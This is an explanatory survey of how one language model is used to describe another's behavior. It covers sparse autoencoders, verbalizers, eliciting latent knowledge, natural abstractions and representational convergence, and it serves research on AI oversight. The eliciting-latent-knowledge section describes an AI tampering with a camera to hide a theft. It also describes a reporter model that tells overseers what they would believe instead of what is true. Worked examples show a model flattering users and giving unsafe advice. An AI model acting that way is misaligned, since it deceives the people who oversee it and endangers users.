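# When one AI model describes another: which behaviors its concepts miss

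## What it means for one model to describe another

A large language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Its developers cannot tell from its code how it will behave, so they study the text it writes or the numbers it computes while writing. There is far too much of either for people to read, so researchers increasingly use a second language model to read it. The second model has only the concepts it learned in its own training, which may have ended earlier than the first model's or used different data. If a behavior falls outside those concepts, the second model may leave it out of the description or give it the wrong name.

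Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, used Llama 3.3 70B, an open model that Meta released in 2024, to describe answers from ten newer systems, including Grok-4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers fed Llama each answer as input, recorded which of its internal features became active, and compared the counts for one system with those for the others. Llama is the reader model, the one that describes. The ten systems are subject models, the ones whose behavior is described (many papers write "target model").

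### Activations, features and labels

As a model processes a text, each of its layers computes a list of numbers, called an activation, for every token. A single number in an activation rarely corresponds to anything a person would recognize, because models represent more properties in an activation than it has numbers. Researchers therefore look for features, which are directions in the space of activations that each tend to stand for one recognizable property, such as mentions of dogs. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) defines a concept as a human-understandable description of a pattern that a model has learned to represent. A concept is thus someone's account of a feature, and it may not match what the feature actually represents.

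The usual tool for finding features is a sparse autoencoder, or SAE, a small network that researchers train on the activations of one model, typically at one layer. It rewrites each activation $x$ as a list of feature strengths $a$, and then rebuilds the activation from that list:

$$a = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,a + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The SAE learns the matrices $W$ and offsets $b$, and the function $\sigma$ sets many entries of $a$ to zero. The list $a$ is longer than $x$, but training penalizes non-zero entries, so only a few features are active on each token. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of one feature, so the rebuilt activation $\hat{x}$ is a weighted sum of a few directions. *Towards data-centric interpretability with sparse autoencoders*, an earlier write-up of the same project, reports that Llama's SAE has 65,536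 features, of which 121 are active on an average token. Variance explained, a number from 0 to 1, is the share of the variation in $x$ that $\hat{x}$ recovers, and the SAE has no features to name for the rest.

*Qwen-Scope* (2026), which presents a set of SAEs for the Qwen models, calls such features a "candidate vocabulary" for a model's internal state. A reader's vocabulary, in this sense, is the fixed set of features, labels or words it can use in a description. An SAE's vocabulary depends on its training data as well as on the model. Llama's SAE learned its features from a collection of chatbot conversations published in 2023, before any of the ten subject models existed.

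Features come out of training without names. To label a feature, Jiang and colleagues give a language model ten phrases that activate the feature and ten that do not, and have it write a short description of the difference. This method comes from Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024). In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, they showed their labelling model excerpts of only 32 tokens, and expected it to do badly on features that depend on longer stretches of text.

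A label describes when a feature is active. To learn what the feature does, researchers use steering, which means adding a multiple of its direction to the activations while the model runs and seeing how the output changes. This works only in the model the feature came from. Steering Llama along a direction labelled "asks for clarification" changes Llama's answers but reveals nothing about the inside of Grok-4.

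### What reaches the reader

Researchers set up the reader in three ways, which supply it with different information.

The Llama case uses text reading, in which the reader receives only the subject model's text. The method therefore works on any model, including closed ones whose activations outsiders cannot obtain, and one reader can serve for all of them. But if two subject models write the same answer for different reasons, the reader computes the same activations for both, so the descriptions are identical. When a feature for sarcasm is active, it shows that Llama represented the answer as sarcastic, but not whether the subject model did so while writing it.

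In activation reading, researchers record an activation in the subject model and pass it to the reader through a learned map. They need the map because activations in the two models may have different numbers of dimensions, and the same direction may not represent the same property in both. The simple choice is an affine map, which multiplies the activation by a matrix and adds an offset, both fitted to data from the two models. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) describes a more elaborate map, an adapter that converts each activation into a sequence of vectors that replace words in the reader's input. Training begins with reconstructing the subject's input text from those vectors, then moves on to answering questions about the text, such as what a person's profession was. In use, the reader gets the question and the vectors but not the source text.

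A verbalizer is a language model that takes in an activation and describes it in free text, without needing a list of features. In a natural language autoencoder, the verbalizer describes an activation in English, and a second model rebuilds the activation from that description. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt activation closely matches the original. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) explains that ordinary English replaces the learned dictionary of an SAE. I doubt the verbalizer's vocabulary is unlimited in practice, even though it writes in ordinary English.

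The verbalizer's vocabulary is narrower in practice than it sounds, because its training starts from summaries that the model Claude wrote of the text before each activation. A penalty then keeps the verbalizer's wording close to that starting style.

Activation reading is attractive because it offers access to what Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, call privileged information, which someone can get by inspecting a model's internal states but not by prompting it. But activations also carry information about the input text, so a description drawn from them may contain nothing privileged. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, formalizes the condition that activations give an advantage only on claims that a given transcript leaves open. For example, a transcript settles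 whether an answer mentions rice, but not what the model was planning when it wrote the answer.

To build a shared list of features, researchers run the same text through both models and train a single list to reconstruct both sets of activations. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) does this with a crosscoder, an SAE with a separate encoder and decoder for each model. Different models split text into different tokens, so the activations must first be aligned. The procedure widens a window in each token sequence until the windows contain the same text, then pairs the activations found there. Each shared feature then has one direction in each model. This arrangement provides the most information, since it uses both models' activations for identical input, but it requires access to both models' internals.

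The line between a shared list and activation reading is not always clear. *SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) trains one list on four models, then freezes the list and attaches further models. A model added later can only have its activations expressed in entries learned from the first four. *One Adapter Pair per Model* (Kim, Mun and Han, 2026) combines the two approaches. It gives each model $m$ an encoder $E_m$ into a common space and a decoder $D_m$ out of it. Researchers can apply one SAE to the common space, or compute $D_c(E_m(h))$ to carry an activation $h$ from model $m$ into model $c$, which already has a verbalizer.

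### A small example, start to finish

Suppose a user asks two subject models whether last night's rice can go in the freezer. Model A answers, "Yes, if it went into the fridge within an hour or two. Did it sit out overnight? Tell me and I can be more exact." Model B answers, "Certainly! Rice freezes well and keeps for a month, even if it sat out all night." The reader sees only the text and has only four features with which to describe it.

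It processes answer A token by token. Feature 2 has strength 0 on "Yes", 1.2 on "Did", 2.6 on "Tell" and 3.4 on "exact", its highest value anywhere in the answer. The researchers keep that 3.4 and discard the rest, and with it any record of where the feature was active or how often. They do the same for every feature and both answers (all the numbers here are invented):

| Feature | Label | Answer A | Answer B |
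|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | advice on storing food | 4.1 | 3.8 |
| 2 | requests for more detail from the user | 3.4 | 0 |
| 3 | eager agreement at the start of a reply | 0 | 2.9 |
| 4 | lengths of time | 1.7 | 2.2 |

Next, every non-zero value becomes a 1. Answer A becomes (1, 1, 0, 1) and answer B becomes (1, 0, 1, 1), so subtracting B from A leaves (0, 1, −1, 0). The features for food storage and lengths of time cancel. The labels of the other two features give the description that model A asks the user for more detail and model B opens with eager agreement.

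One answer from each model proves little, so in practice researchers count over many prompts. If feature 2 is active in 540 of A's 1,000 answers and 130 of B's, the difference is 41 percentage points. A language model summarizes the labels with the largest differences in a few sentences. Researchers then ask a judge, which is also a language model, whether each answer has the stated properties. The judge can catch false reports but not omissions, because it checks only properties derived from the features.

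The description also omits the most important difference between the models. Answer B recommends freezing cooked rice that has stood at room temperature overnight, even though such rice can grow bacteria whose toxins survive reheating. None of the four features represents unsafe advice, and both answers score a 1 for food storage, so that feature shows no difference between them.

### Five ways of missing a behavior

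Such a gap may come from an ontology mismatch, where two systems' concepts differ in a way that keeps one from stating exactly what the other represents. This happens between people too. Shaw and Gaines point out in *Comparing Conceptual Structures* that experts may use the same term for different concepts, or different terms for the same concept. Alignment theory has a related problem called ontology identification, which the Alignment Research Center (ARC) links to the task of mapping an AI's model of the world onto a human's.

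A reader can also have the right concept and still miss the behavior. The possibilities come to five:

1. The concept is absent from the vocabulary. No feature stands for unsafe advice, so the danger in answer B has nothing to activate.
2. The concept has a feature, but the feature is unlabelled or mislabelled. A feature for unsafe advice is active on answer B, but its label reads "mentions of night".
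3. The concept is too broad. A feature labelled "health and safety" is active both on a warning about old rice and on a recommendation to eat it.
4. The reader substitutes its own nearest concept. The subject's activation encodes that Alice comes from Norway, the verbalizer's own training tied her name to Canada, and the description reads "Canada".
5. The property is present in the text, but the reader cannot compute it. A newer model's proof fails at line nine, in full view, and the older reader cannot follow the mathematics well enough for its activations to reflect the error.

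Missing labels are easy to find in real vocabularies. Of the 65,536 features in Llama's SAE, Jiang and colleagues found labels for 61,521. They suggest that Goodfire, the company behind the SAE, had removed many harmful features. If that is the reason, the 4,015 missing labels are not a random sample, and they are concentrated among the features a safety researcher would most want labeled. *Follow the Features* (2026) uses public labels for another set of SAEs. Of the four features it lists as most important, one has no description, and two others have descriptions but no recorded examples to check them against.

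Denamganaï measures the breadth of a statement $c$ by $-\log \mu(c)$, where $\mu(c)$ is the share of activations it is true of. In base 2, a statement true of half of all activations scores 1, and a statement true of one in 1,024 scores 10. "The model is processing text" is true of every activation but scores 0, so accuracy alone is a poor test of a description.

The repair depends on the cause. Relabelling takes little effort and fixes a bad label. An absent concept requires new features and possibly a new reader, since a model is unlikely to represent a concept that its training data lacked, as Feldhus and Kopf note. A larger SAE would not help with the flawed proof, because an SAE can only pick out what the reader's activations already contain. Activation reading might help if the subject model's activations represent the error and the map preserves that information, but the verbalizer's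 answer may come from its own training instead. The finished description seldom shows which problem occurred, because an absent concept, an unlabelled feature and an uncomputable property all result in the same omission, while a wrong label and a substituted concept both produce a fluent but false sentence.

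## Theoretical arguments: when one vocabulary can express another's concepts

Some gaps in a description would remain however well researchers labelled the reader's features, because the reader has no concept that corresponds to what the subject model represents. Theorists have tried to work out when this happens, mostly for a person trying to understand an AI system, but much of their reasoning also applies to one model reading another.

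### Eliciting latent knowledge

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagined an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. One part of the system, the predictor, takes in the camera's view and a proposed sequence of actions, and forecasts what the camera will show afterwards. People watch the forecast video and approve the actions if the diamond looks safe. Some sequences are too complicated for people to follow, and one of them might let a thief take the diamond while a convincing picture of it stays in front of the lens. The forecast video would look fine, but the predictor must have represented the tampering somewhere in order to forecast what the camera would show after the theft.

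Researchers could train a second component, the reporter, to answer questions using the predictor's internal computation. They can supply correct answers only for cases that people understand, and two very different reporters would answer all of those correctly. Christiano and colleagues call one the direct translator. It converts the predictor's variables into human ones. For example, if the predictor tracks what occupies every point in space, the translator looks up where the diamond is and reports "in the vault" or "in a robber's pack". The other, the human simulator, takes only the video and the actions from the predictor and works out what a person who saw them would believe, so it reports that the diamond is safe whenever the tampering would fool a person. If people mislabel some training cases, training favors the simulator because it reproduces their mistakes.

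Activation reading has the same ambiguity. A verbalizer that answers questions correctly from a subject model's activations may have learned what those activations represent, or it may have learned to recover the input text and answer from that alone. Accuracy on questions the verbalizer could answer from the text doesn't show which it learned. Training that starts with text reconstruction, as in *Universal Activation Verbalizer*, seems well suited to producing a simulator.

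The difficulty of translating between two vocabularies depends on how their concepts differ. Christiano and colleagues describe an AI that represents atoms where people think of solid objects, and another that makes forecasts about society using unfamiliar sociological principles, without representing any individual's beliefs. They worry most about messier mismatches, in which parts of the computation have no short explanation in human terms and are neither simply more detailed nor simply more abstract than human concepts.

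Training might still settle on the translator if it were simpler than the simulator. The translator needs only a dictionary, while the simulator needs a whole model of human reasoning. But Christiano and colleagues argue that the dictionary has no obvious maximum size. As the predictor's model of the world grows, each human concept may become a longer function of the predictor's variables, while the simulator stays the same size. A similar objection applies to penalizing slow reporters. For one model reading another, this suggests that faithful translation gets more complex as subject models improve, and that a verbalizer under pressure to stay simple may describe its own reading of the text instead.

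These arguments are counterexamples. ARC looks for them and rejects a training method once someone describes a plausible case in which the method fails, even if that case is rare.

### The natural abstraction hypothesis

The alignment researcher John Wentworth gave the main reason to expect concepts to match. *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (Wentworth, 2021) divides the hypothesis into three claims: that for most physical systems, a short summary contains everything relevant to distant parts of the world; that people's everyday concepts are those summaries; and that many kinds of mind, including artificial ones, learn roughly the same summaries. For example, a gear consists of an enormous number of moving atoms, but anyone predicting the rest of the gearbox needs only its angle of rotation. In a box of bouncing balls, chaos soon erases every detail of the starting state except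 a few conserved quantities, so any observer predicting its later state has little else to use.

Whether minds converge is an empirical question, but there is a theorem about when one agent's concept must be expressible in another's. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who make identical predictions about two parts of the world, $X_1$ and $X_2$. Each explains the data with their own hidden variable, $\Lambda^A$ for Alice and $\Lambda^B$ for Bob. Identical predictions do not guarantee similar variables, a point Wentworth and Lorell take from the philosopher W. V. O. Quine. They therefore add two conditions.

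Mediation requires that a variable account for everything the two parts have in common, so that given its value they are independent:

$$P(X_1, X_2 \mid \Lambda) = P(X_1 \mid \Lambda)\,P(X_2 \mid \Lambda)$$

Redundancy requires that either part alone be enough to work out the variable:

$$\Lambda = f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2)$$

A variable that meets both conditions is a natural latent. The standard example is the temperature of a gas. A thermometer in either half of the container gives the same reading, and once the temperature is known, the molecules in one half carry no further information about those in the other.

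The theorem states that if both agents' variables mediate, Alice can be certain that hers is a function of Bob's exactly when hers is a natural latent. If Alice's variable is a natural latent, either $X_1$ or $X_2$ alone determines it, so it is part of what they have in common. Bob's variable mediates, so it must contain everything they have in common, and it therefore determines Alice's. Conversely, Bob could use either $X_1$ or $X_2$ itself as his variable. Alice's variable is a function of his in both cases only if each part alone determines it.

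The result still holds approximately when its conditions are only approximately met. Suppose someone flips a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000. Whether heads or tails came up more often in the first batch can nearly always be inferred from the second, with 0.058 bits of uncertainty remaining on average. Wentworth and Lorell's bound then guarantees that anyone who knows the coin's bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the first batch's majority.

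For language models, the theorem is most useful for persistent traits. If a subject model habitually flatters its users, a few thousand of its answers reveal the habit about as well as the next few thousand do. A reader that fully accounted for what the two batches have in common would need variables that determine the flattery, even if it gave them other names. The theorem's guarantee does not cover rare behaviors, including some that safety researchers most want to find, because most batches would contain no trace of a behavior that appears in one answer in a million.

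The theorem assumes that the two models make identical predictions, which is a serious restriction. An older reader predicts text less well than a newer subject model, and when a proof has an error at line nine, their predictions may differ on exactly what the reader is supposed to report. Even where the theorem applies, it guarantees only that some function of the reader's variables gives the subject's concept. That function might combine hundreds of features, none with a useful label. Wentworth and Lorell still leave the agents with "the hard work of figuring out which words refer to natural latents".

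*Natural Abstractions* (Chan, Lang and Jenner, 2023), a critical review of Wentworth's research, separates the hypothesis that many systems learn similar abstractions from the proposed mathematical description of those abstractions. A proof about the mathematics therefore leaves the hypothesis open. Condensation, a newer theory (Eisenstat, 2025), uses different definitions to support a similar conclusion. *elementary condensation* states, roughly, that any two agents who divide up the data well enough will agree on what its concepts are. A real reader may not divide up the data well enough for this to apply.

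Wentworth and Lorell cite two kinds of evidence that concepts converge. The first is that babies learn a word from a handful of examples, so they must already have most of the concept. The second is work on artificial networks, including the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which proposes that different networks are approaching a common representation. Current language models also learn from much the same human writing, and that alone could make them alike. Either explanation would help a reader of ordinary text, but if shared writing is the cause, the agreement may not extend to skills that a model learns by trial and error.

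### The argument for new words

Game-playing systems are the clearest case of such skills. In 2016 AlphaGo, a Go program from Google DeepMind, startled expert players with its 37th move in its second game against Lee Sedol, and it went on to win. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can’t Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, suggest that the move may have been based on a general pattern in the board position that people had not thought of.

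Hewitt and colleagues start from the premise that people and machines divide up the world differently. Each has concepts the other lacks, and even the concepts they seem to share differ on close inspection. Their second premise is that a useful word is general enough to reuse and specific enough to be informative. An exact account of every number in a network is too detailed to help anyone, and a remark such as "it gives up material for position" is too vague to predict the next move. They conclude that people need new words for machine concepts, at a level of detail between these extremes.

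Hewitt and colleagues also expect new words to reduce wishful interpretation. In 2017 OpenAI found a single unit in a network that tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and called it the sentiment neuron. Hewitt and colleagues would write $\text{sentiment}_M$, using the subscript to remind readers that the machine's version probably differs from the human one in ways nobody has yet worked out. The same caution applies to SAE feature labels, nearly all of which use ordinary words.

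People often explain unfamiliar things by combining familiar words, and English has no fixed limit on what it can describe. Hewitt and colleagues largely concede this. They accept that a long description may exist for any concept, but answer that a language without the word "house" would be hopelessly clumsy and could not form "houseboat" or "courthouse". Their argument therefore shows that describing a concept in existing words can be unwieldy, but not that it is impossible. Length still matters here, because a summary of a few sentences has no room for a paragraph-long definition. A reader limited to a list of features cannot write such a definition at all, because it can only report which features are active. A verbalizer can combine words freely, provided its training has taught it to do so for concepts that its training examples never described.

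Another reply is that a stronger model's concepts may include all of ours, along with many more. That would help the stronger model understand people and help a newer model describe an older one. But when an older model describes a newer one, the older model has the smaller set of concepts, and the behaviors at issue are the ones that require concepts it lacks.

People can learn some concepts that a model has and they lack. Hewitt and colleagues report that Schut and colleagues (2023) extracted concepts that went beyond human play from the chess program AlphaZero and taught them to four leading grandmasters, all world champions in some format. A reader model with frozen weights and a finished feature list has no comparable way to learn unless researchers retrain it or explain the concept in its prompt.

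*Asking without Telling* (2020), an early study of language models, trained classifiers to give yes-or-no answers by first sorting examples into subclasses that were not specified in advance. For BERT and ELMo, two language models of the period, the subclasses were stable, and some matched familiar categories, such as whether a name belonged to a person. Others, such as a division between large and small numbers, were absent from the standard human labels. These distinctions are easy to state in English once someone has noticed them, which suggests that in some cases people lack a word for a distinction only because they haven't noticed it.

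### Whether neural networks have an ontology

Two systems can have mismatched ontologies only if each has an ontology. A mind is usually pictured as first sorting its input into objects and categories, then reasoning about them. Human thinking seems this way to people themselves, but a neural network may work differently. Its layers repeatedly transform the input by similar operations, and there may be no layer at which sorting ends and reasoning begins. Or there may be many places to draw the line, each giving a different set of categories for the same network. The concepts attributed to the model would then depend on the layer chosen.

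Christiano and colleagues anticipate part of this doubt. They model the predictor as a simple network of variables linked by probabilities, and agree that any real model will be messier. They defend the simplification by arguing that a method that fails in the simple case is unlikely to work in a messier one. That is reasonable for showing that a method can fail, but it gives less support to the hope that a complete dictionary between two models exists.

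A weaker notion may be enough for describing behavior. Researchers can use two formal measures to determine which distinctions in the subject's behavior the reader can recover, without settling what either model's concepts are.

### Measuring capture by projection

The simpler measure treats a behavior as a direction in activation space and asks how much of it a feature's direction covers. For a behavior direction $b$ and a feature direction $f$,

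$$\text{share captured} = \frac{(b \cdot f)^2}{\lVert b \rVert^2 \, \lVert f \rVert^2}$$

In an invented two-dimensional space, the first axis stands for agreement with the user and the second for praise. Flattery combines them in the direction $b = (3, 4)$, which has squared length $9 + 16 = 25$. A feature along the first axis, $(1, 0)$, captures $9/25$, or 36%, of that squared length and misses the 64% that comes from praise.

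Now suppose that the reader's only feature lies along $(1, 1)$. It captures $49/50$, or 98%. But the label writer saw that this feature was most active on replies from shop assistants and called it "customer service", so the label describes something else even though the feature's direction is nearly perfect.

A feature can score high for covering one behavior and still fail to separate it from similar behaviors. Let $(4, 3)$ be the direction for giving in to a user who insists on a mistake, a behavior with more agreement and less praise. The feature along $(1, 1)$ captures 98% of this direction too, and both behaviors produce the same reading, $7/\sqrt{2}$, or about 4.95, so the reader cannot tell them apart.

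Real vocabularies have thousands of features. Llama's SAE has several times as many features as an activation has numbers, so the features together can almost certainly reproduce any direction exactly. But only a few are active on any one token, so the relevant score is the share of the direction that a small set of features captures. When the behavior comes from another model, its direction must first pass through a fitted map, and errors in the map then count as gaps in the vocabulary.

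### Usable information

Projection does not apply when the reader sees only text, because the behavior has no direction in the reader's space until the reader computes one. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) offers a measure that covers this case. It starts with the example of an intercepted, encrypted message. Under the standard definition of information, which assumes unlimited computing power, the message contains information about the sender's plans because it could eventually be decrypted, but an actual reader can learn almost nothing from it.

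Xu and colleagues therefore measure information relative to $\mathcal{V}$, the set of prediction rules that the observer is able to use. Let $Y$ be the trait to predict and $X$ the evidence, and let $f[x](y)$ be the probability that rule $f$ gives to the true value $y$ after seeing $x$. Then

$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\big[-\log_2 f[x](y)\big]$$

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid \varnothing) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X)$$

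The first line is the uncertainty that remains when the observer uses its best available rule. The second is how much the evidence reduces that uncertainty, where $\varnothing$ means no evidence.

Suppose half of a collection of proofs contain an error. Without reading a proof, an observer has 1 bit of uncertainty about whether it is sound. A classifier that is right 97% of the time, and always states 97% confidence, leaves

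$$0.97 \log_2 \tfrac{1}{0.97} + 0.03 \log_2 \tfrac{1}{0.03} \approx 0.19 \text{ bits}$$

so it extracts about 0.81 bits per proof. A weaker reader that is right 60% of the time, and states 60% confidence, leaves about 0.97 bits and extracts 0.03. Both read the same text, and the classifier gets almost 28 times as much from it.

The weaker reader's score depends on its confidence as well as its accuracy. If it assigned 97% confidence every time, its average penalty would be about 2.05 bits, twice the penalty for ignoring the proofs. The definition rules out negative information by letting the observer ignore the evidence, but real readers do not always do so, and a fluent description seldom includes a confidence level.

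Computation can increase usable information, unlike information in the standard sense. Decrypting a message adds nothing to its content but lets an ordinary reader get much more from it. Reading a model's activations may help in the same way. A subject model that has checked a proof may represent the error in a form that a simple rule can detect, even though it computed its activations from the same text.

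The measure is also directional, and *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) uses this property to compare the representations of different networks. One network's activations may easily predict a trait of another's while the reverse prediction fails, so a single similarity score can obscure which model can describe the other. The paper also defines a conditional version, which counts only what $Z$ adds beyond another variable $W$. With the transcript as $W$ and the activations as $Z$, this version measures the advantage over the transcript that Denamganaï asks activation reading to show.

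Variance explained, the usual score for an SAE, is closely related to usable information. Xu and colleagues show that if the observer can use only linear rules with a fixed amount of noise, usable information equals the share of variance explained multiplied by the total variance. A trait that contributes little to the total variance therefore has little effect on the score, even if it matters a lot to users.

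### Concept frustration

Both measures need someone to specify the behavior in advance. *Concept frustration* (Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) instead looks for signs of a missing concept in how the available concepts relate to each other. Its example is a traveler who believes the Earth is flat and navigates by distance to the North Pole and distance to the South Pole. On the surface, getting closer to one pole always means getting farther from the other. Then the traveler dives into the ocean and gets closer to both. The traveler has no concept of depth, and without it the two concepts contradict each other.

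To detect such cases, the researchers compare two known concepts, $r$ and $l$, with a feature $j$ that an SAE found without human labels. Let $Z_{rl}$ be the similarity between the known concepts, from −1 to 1, and let $S_{rj}$ and $S_{lj}$ be their similarities to the feature. The three are frustrated when

$$\operatorname{sign}(Z_{rl}) \neq \operatorname{sign}(S_{rj}\,S_{lj})$$

If the known concepts have a similarity of −0.5 with each other, and −0.6 and −0.7 with the feature, the product of their similarities with the feature is +0.42. Two concepts that both have negative similarity with the feature should have positive similarity with each other, but these two have negative similarity. The pair's score is the largest absolute value of this product over all features.

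Parisini and colleagues weight geometric similarity by how much each direction in activation space matters for the task at hand. To get the weights, they train a classifier on the task, measure how strongly its prediction responds to each direction, and average over cases where the classifier is unsure. In 50 simulations each of a round and a flat Earth, the weighted score was higher for the round Earth (p = 0.005), while the unweighted score did not differ significantly between the two (p = 0.12).

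They then examined how a missing concept affects a concept bottleneck model, which first estimates a set of named concepts and then makes its prediction from those alone. The model resembles a reader with a fixed vocabulary. Across 600 synthetic datasets, it was less accurate when the missing concept's correlations opposed those among the known concepts than when they reinforced them. An ordinary classifier did about equally well in both cases, so the task itself had not become harder. The bottleneck model also estimated the known concepts less accurately and distorted the relations between them. If readers of language models behave similarly, a missing concept could distort even descriptions that use only the concepts they have.

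For this synthetic setting, Parisini and colleagues derive the best accuracy that the known concepts allow:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{\pi}\arctan\sqrt{\frac{T_1 + 2T_2 + T_3}{T_4 + \sigma^2}}$$

Here $T_1$ is the signal in the known concepts, and $T_2$ is the extent to which the missing concept reinforces or opposes that signal. $T_3$ is the part of the missing signal that can be inferred from the known concepts, $T_4$ is the part that cannot, and $\sigma^2$ is noise. For one known and one missing concept of equal weight, with covariance $c$, $T_1 = 1$, $T_2 = c$ and $T_3 = c^2$. If the denominator is 1, the best accuracy is 75% when the two concepts are unrelated ($c = 0$), 65% at $c = -0.5$ and 81% at $c = 0.5$.

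Two tests used real data. In one, the task was to detect sarcasm in 28,000 news headlines, with positive and negative sentiment as the known concepts and intensity of sentiment as the missing one. In the other, the task was to tell gulls from terns in photographs, with white upperparts and a gull-like shape as the known concepts and a solid wing pattern as the missing one. In both, the frustration between the known concepts fell when the researchers added the missing concept to the model.

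The evidence from these two tests is thin. Each gave a p-value of 0.0488, just under the usual threshold, from ten rounds of cross-validation that reused much of the same training data. The researchers had chosen which concept to leave out because it formed a frustrated triple with the other two. The tests therefore show that the score responds to a known omission, but not whether it can help someone find an unknown one. Neither test had one language model describe another.

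The method's definition also means that it can miss a concept that is independent of the whole vocabulary, because leaving out such a concept may produce no frustration. On the flat Earth, depth is unrelated to either distance, so leaving it out causes no contradiction. In the rice example, the reader's four features may look consistent even though none of them stands for unsafe advice.

### What theory cannot settle

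None of these arguments shows what proportion of a real model's behaviors fall outside a real reader's vocabulary. Wentworth and Lorell note that natural latents do not always exist, and nobody has shown how many of a language model's concepts are natural latents. *The Plan*, Wentworth's 2025 account of the research, calls natural latents a major foothold and reports that the next one has not been found. Christiano and colleagues could not tell whether matching up concepts made up 50% of the remaining problem or 5%.

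Theory also cannot show which reporter a given training run has produced. A translator and a simulator agree on every case that people can check, so telling them apart requires cases where the experimenter knows the answer but the reader could not have inferred it from the text. Measuring usable information likewise requires someone to label each example for the trait first. Researchers can do this for behaviors they already suspect or have planted in a model.

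## Comparisons of trained models: how many features they share

Researchers can also look for similarities between two trained models without choosing a behavior first. They run the same inputs through both models and compare the activations, either one feature at a time or all together. These two methods can give very different results for the same pair of models.

To match single features, researchers record how strongly each feature is active on each of many tokens. If $v_i$ lists the strengths of feature $i$ in model A, and $w_j$ those of feature $j$ in model B, then the score for feature $i$ is its highest correlation with anything in B:

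$$\rho_i = \max_j \,\operatorname{corr}(v_i, w_j)$$

When both features come from SAEs trained on the same model, researchers can compare their directions instead. They use cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, and often count a pair as a match if it scores at least 0.7.

Whole-space indices compare how the two models arrange a set of inputs, without considering individual features. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) takes the distance between every pair of inputs in each model and correlates the two sets of distances. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) makes a related comparison that depends mainly on the directions in which activations vary most. Mutual nearest neighbors finds the $k$ inputs closest to each input in each model and measures what share of these neighbors the two models have in common.

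A pair can score high on these indices even when few of its individual features match, because the indices ignore rotation. Suppose one SAE has three features along the axes of a three-dimensional space, and another has features along $(2,2,1)/3$, $(-2,1,2)/3$ and $(1,-2,2)/3$. The second set is a rotated copy of the first, so the two span the same space. But no feature in one set has a cosine above 0.67 with any feature in the other, so none of them match at the usual cutoff.

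Conversely, features in two models can be active on the same tokens while their directions relate differently to the rest of each model's space. *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (Lan, Torr and colleagues, 2024) found sets of feature pairs whose activations had an average correlation of about 0.6 but whose directions scored only 0.03 on SVCCA, which measures how well linear maps can align two spaces.

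### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis and its critics

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) make the best-known claim about whole representation spaces in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. They argue that as networks grow, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, whatever kind of data they learn from. Their main evidence is that as vision and language models get larger, their representations become more alike in which data points are close together. Shared text cannot easily explain this similarity when the vision model was trained only on images.

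Huh and colleagues tested this on 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia. They gave each image to one model and its caption to the other, then compared the ten nearest neighbors in each model. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, object that such a small collection makes agreement too easy. If it contains only two cars, both models will put them together because nothing else is closer. In a larger collection, the vision model might pick a car photographed from the same angle, while the language model picks a caption about the same make.

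When Koepke and colleagues enlarged the collection to 15 million items, the overlap between one vision model and one language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. In collections that large, pairs of language models and pairs of vision models kept overlaps between 0.35 and 0.62. The overlap between vision and language models held steady when the neighborhood was set to 1% of the collection. Vision and language models thus group items into similar broad categories but order the items within them differently.

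Some indices also give high scores to unrelated activations. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, measured this chance score by shuffling which caption went with which image and recomputing the index. With $n$ inputs and $d$ numbers per activation, the chance score for CKA grows roughly as $d/n$, so wider models look more alike. Deeper models also get higher scores by chance, because researchers usually report the best-matching pair of layers, and deeper models have more pairs to choose from. For nearest neighbors, the chance score is only $k/(n-1)$, about 0.01 in the original test.

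After correction, the apparent convergence on whole-space indices such as CKA largely disappeared, but the overlap between neighbors remained. Gröger and colleagues conclude that networks converge on which items are near each other, but not on how far apart they are. Koepke and colleagues reply that the remaining agreement is still coarse, because ten neighbors out of 1,024 is about 1% of the collection.

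### Whether similarity grows with capability

Huh and colleagues expected stronger language models to resemble vision models more closely. Koepke and colleagues repeated the test with 55 language models and found that the newest ones did not continue the trend on benchmarks of reasoning and knowledge. The old trend line predicted the newest models' similarity scores less accurately than the average of those scores would have.

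Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, attribute much of this to poor captions. Across 21 language models, similarity to a vision model correlated with accuracy on MMLU, a broad knowledge exam, at 0.66 with careful, detailed captions written by people and at 0.46 with short Wikipedia captions. Scores on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, did not correlate significantly with similarity even with the detailed captions. So similarity may keep increasing as models learn more about the world, but a newer model that is better mainly at mathematical reasoning need not be any more similar to the others.

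The training objective also matters. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) reports that a 109-million-parameter text encoder, trained with an objective other than next-token prediction, aligned with vision better than language models 660 times its size. In *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures*, Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026) argue that part of the mismatch is inherent in the data, so scale will not remove it.

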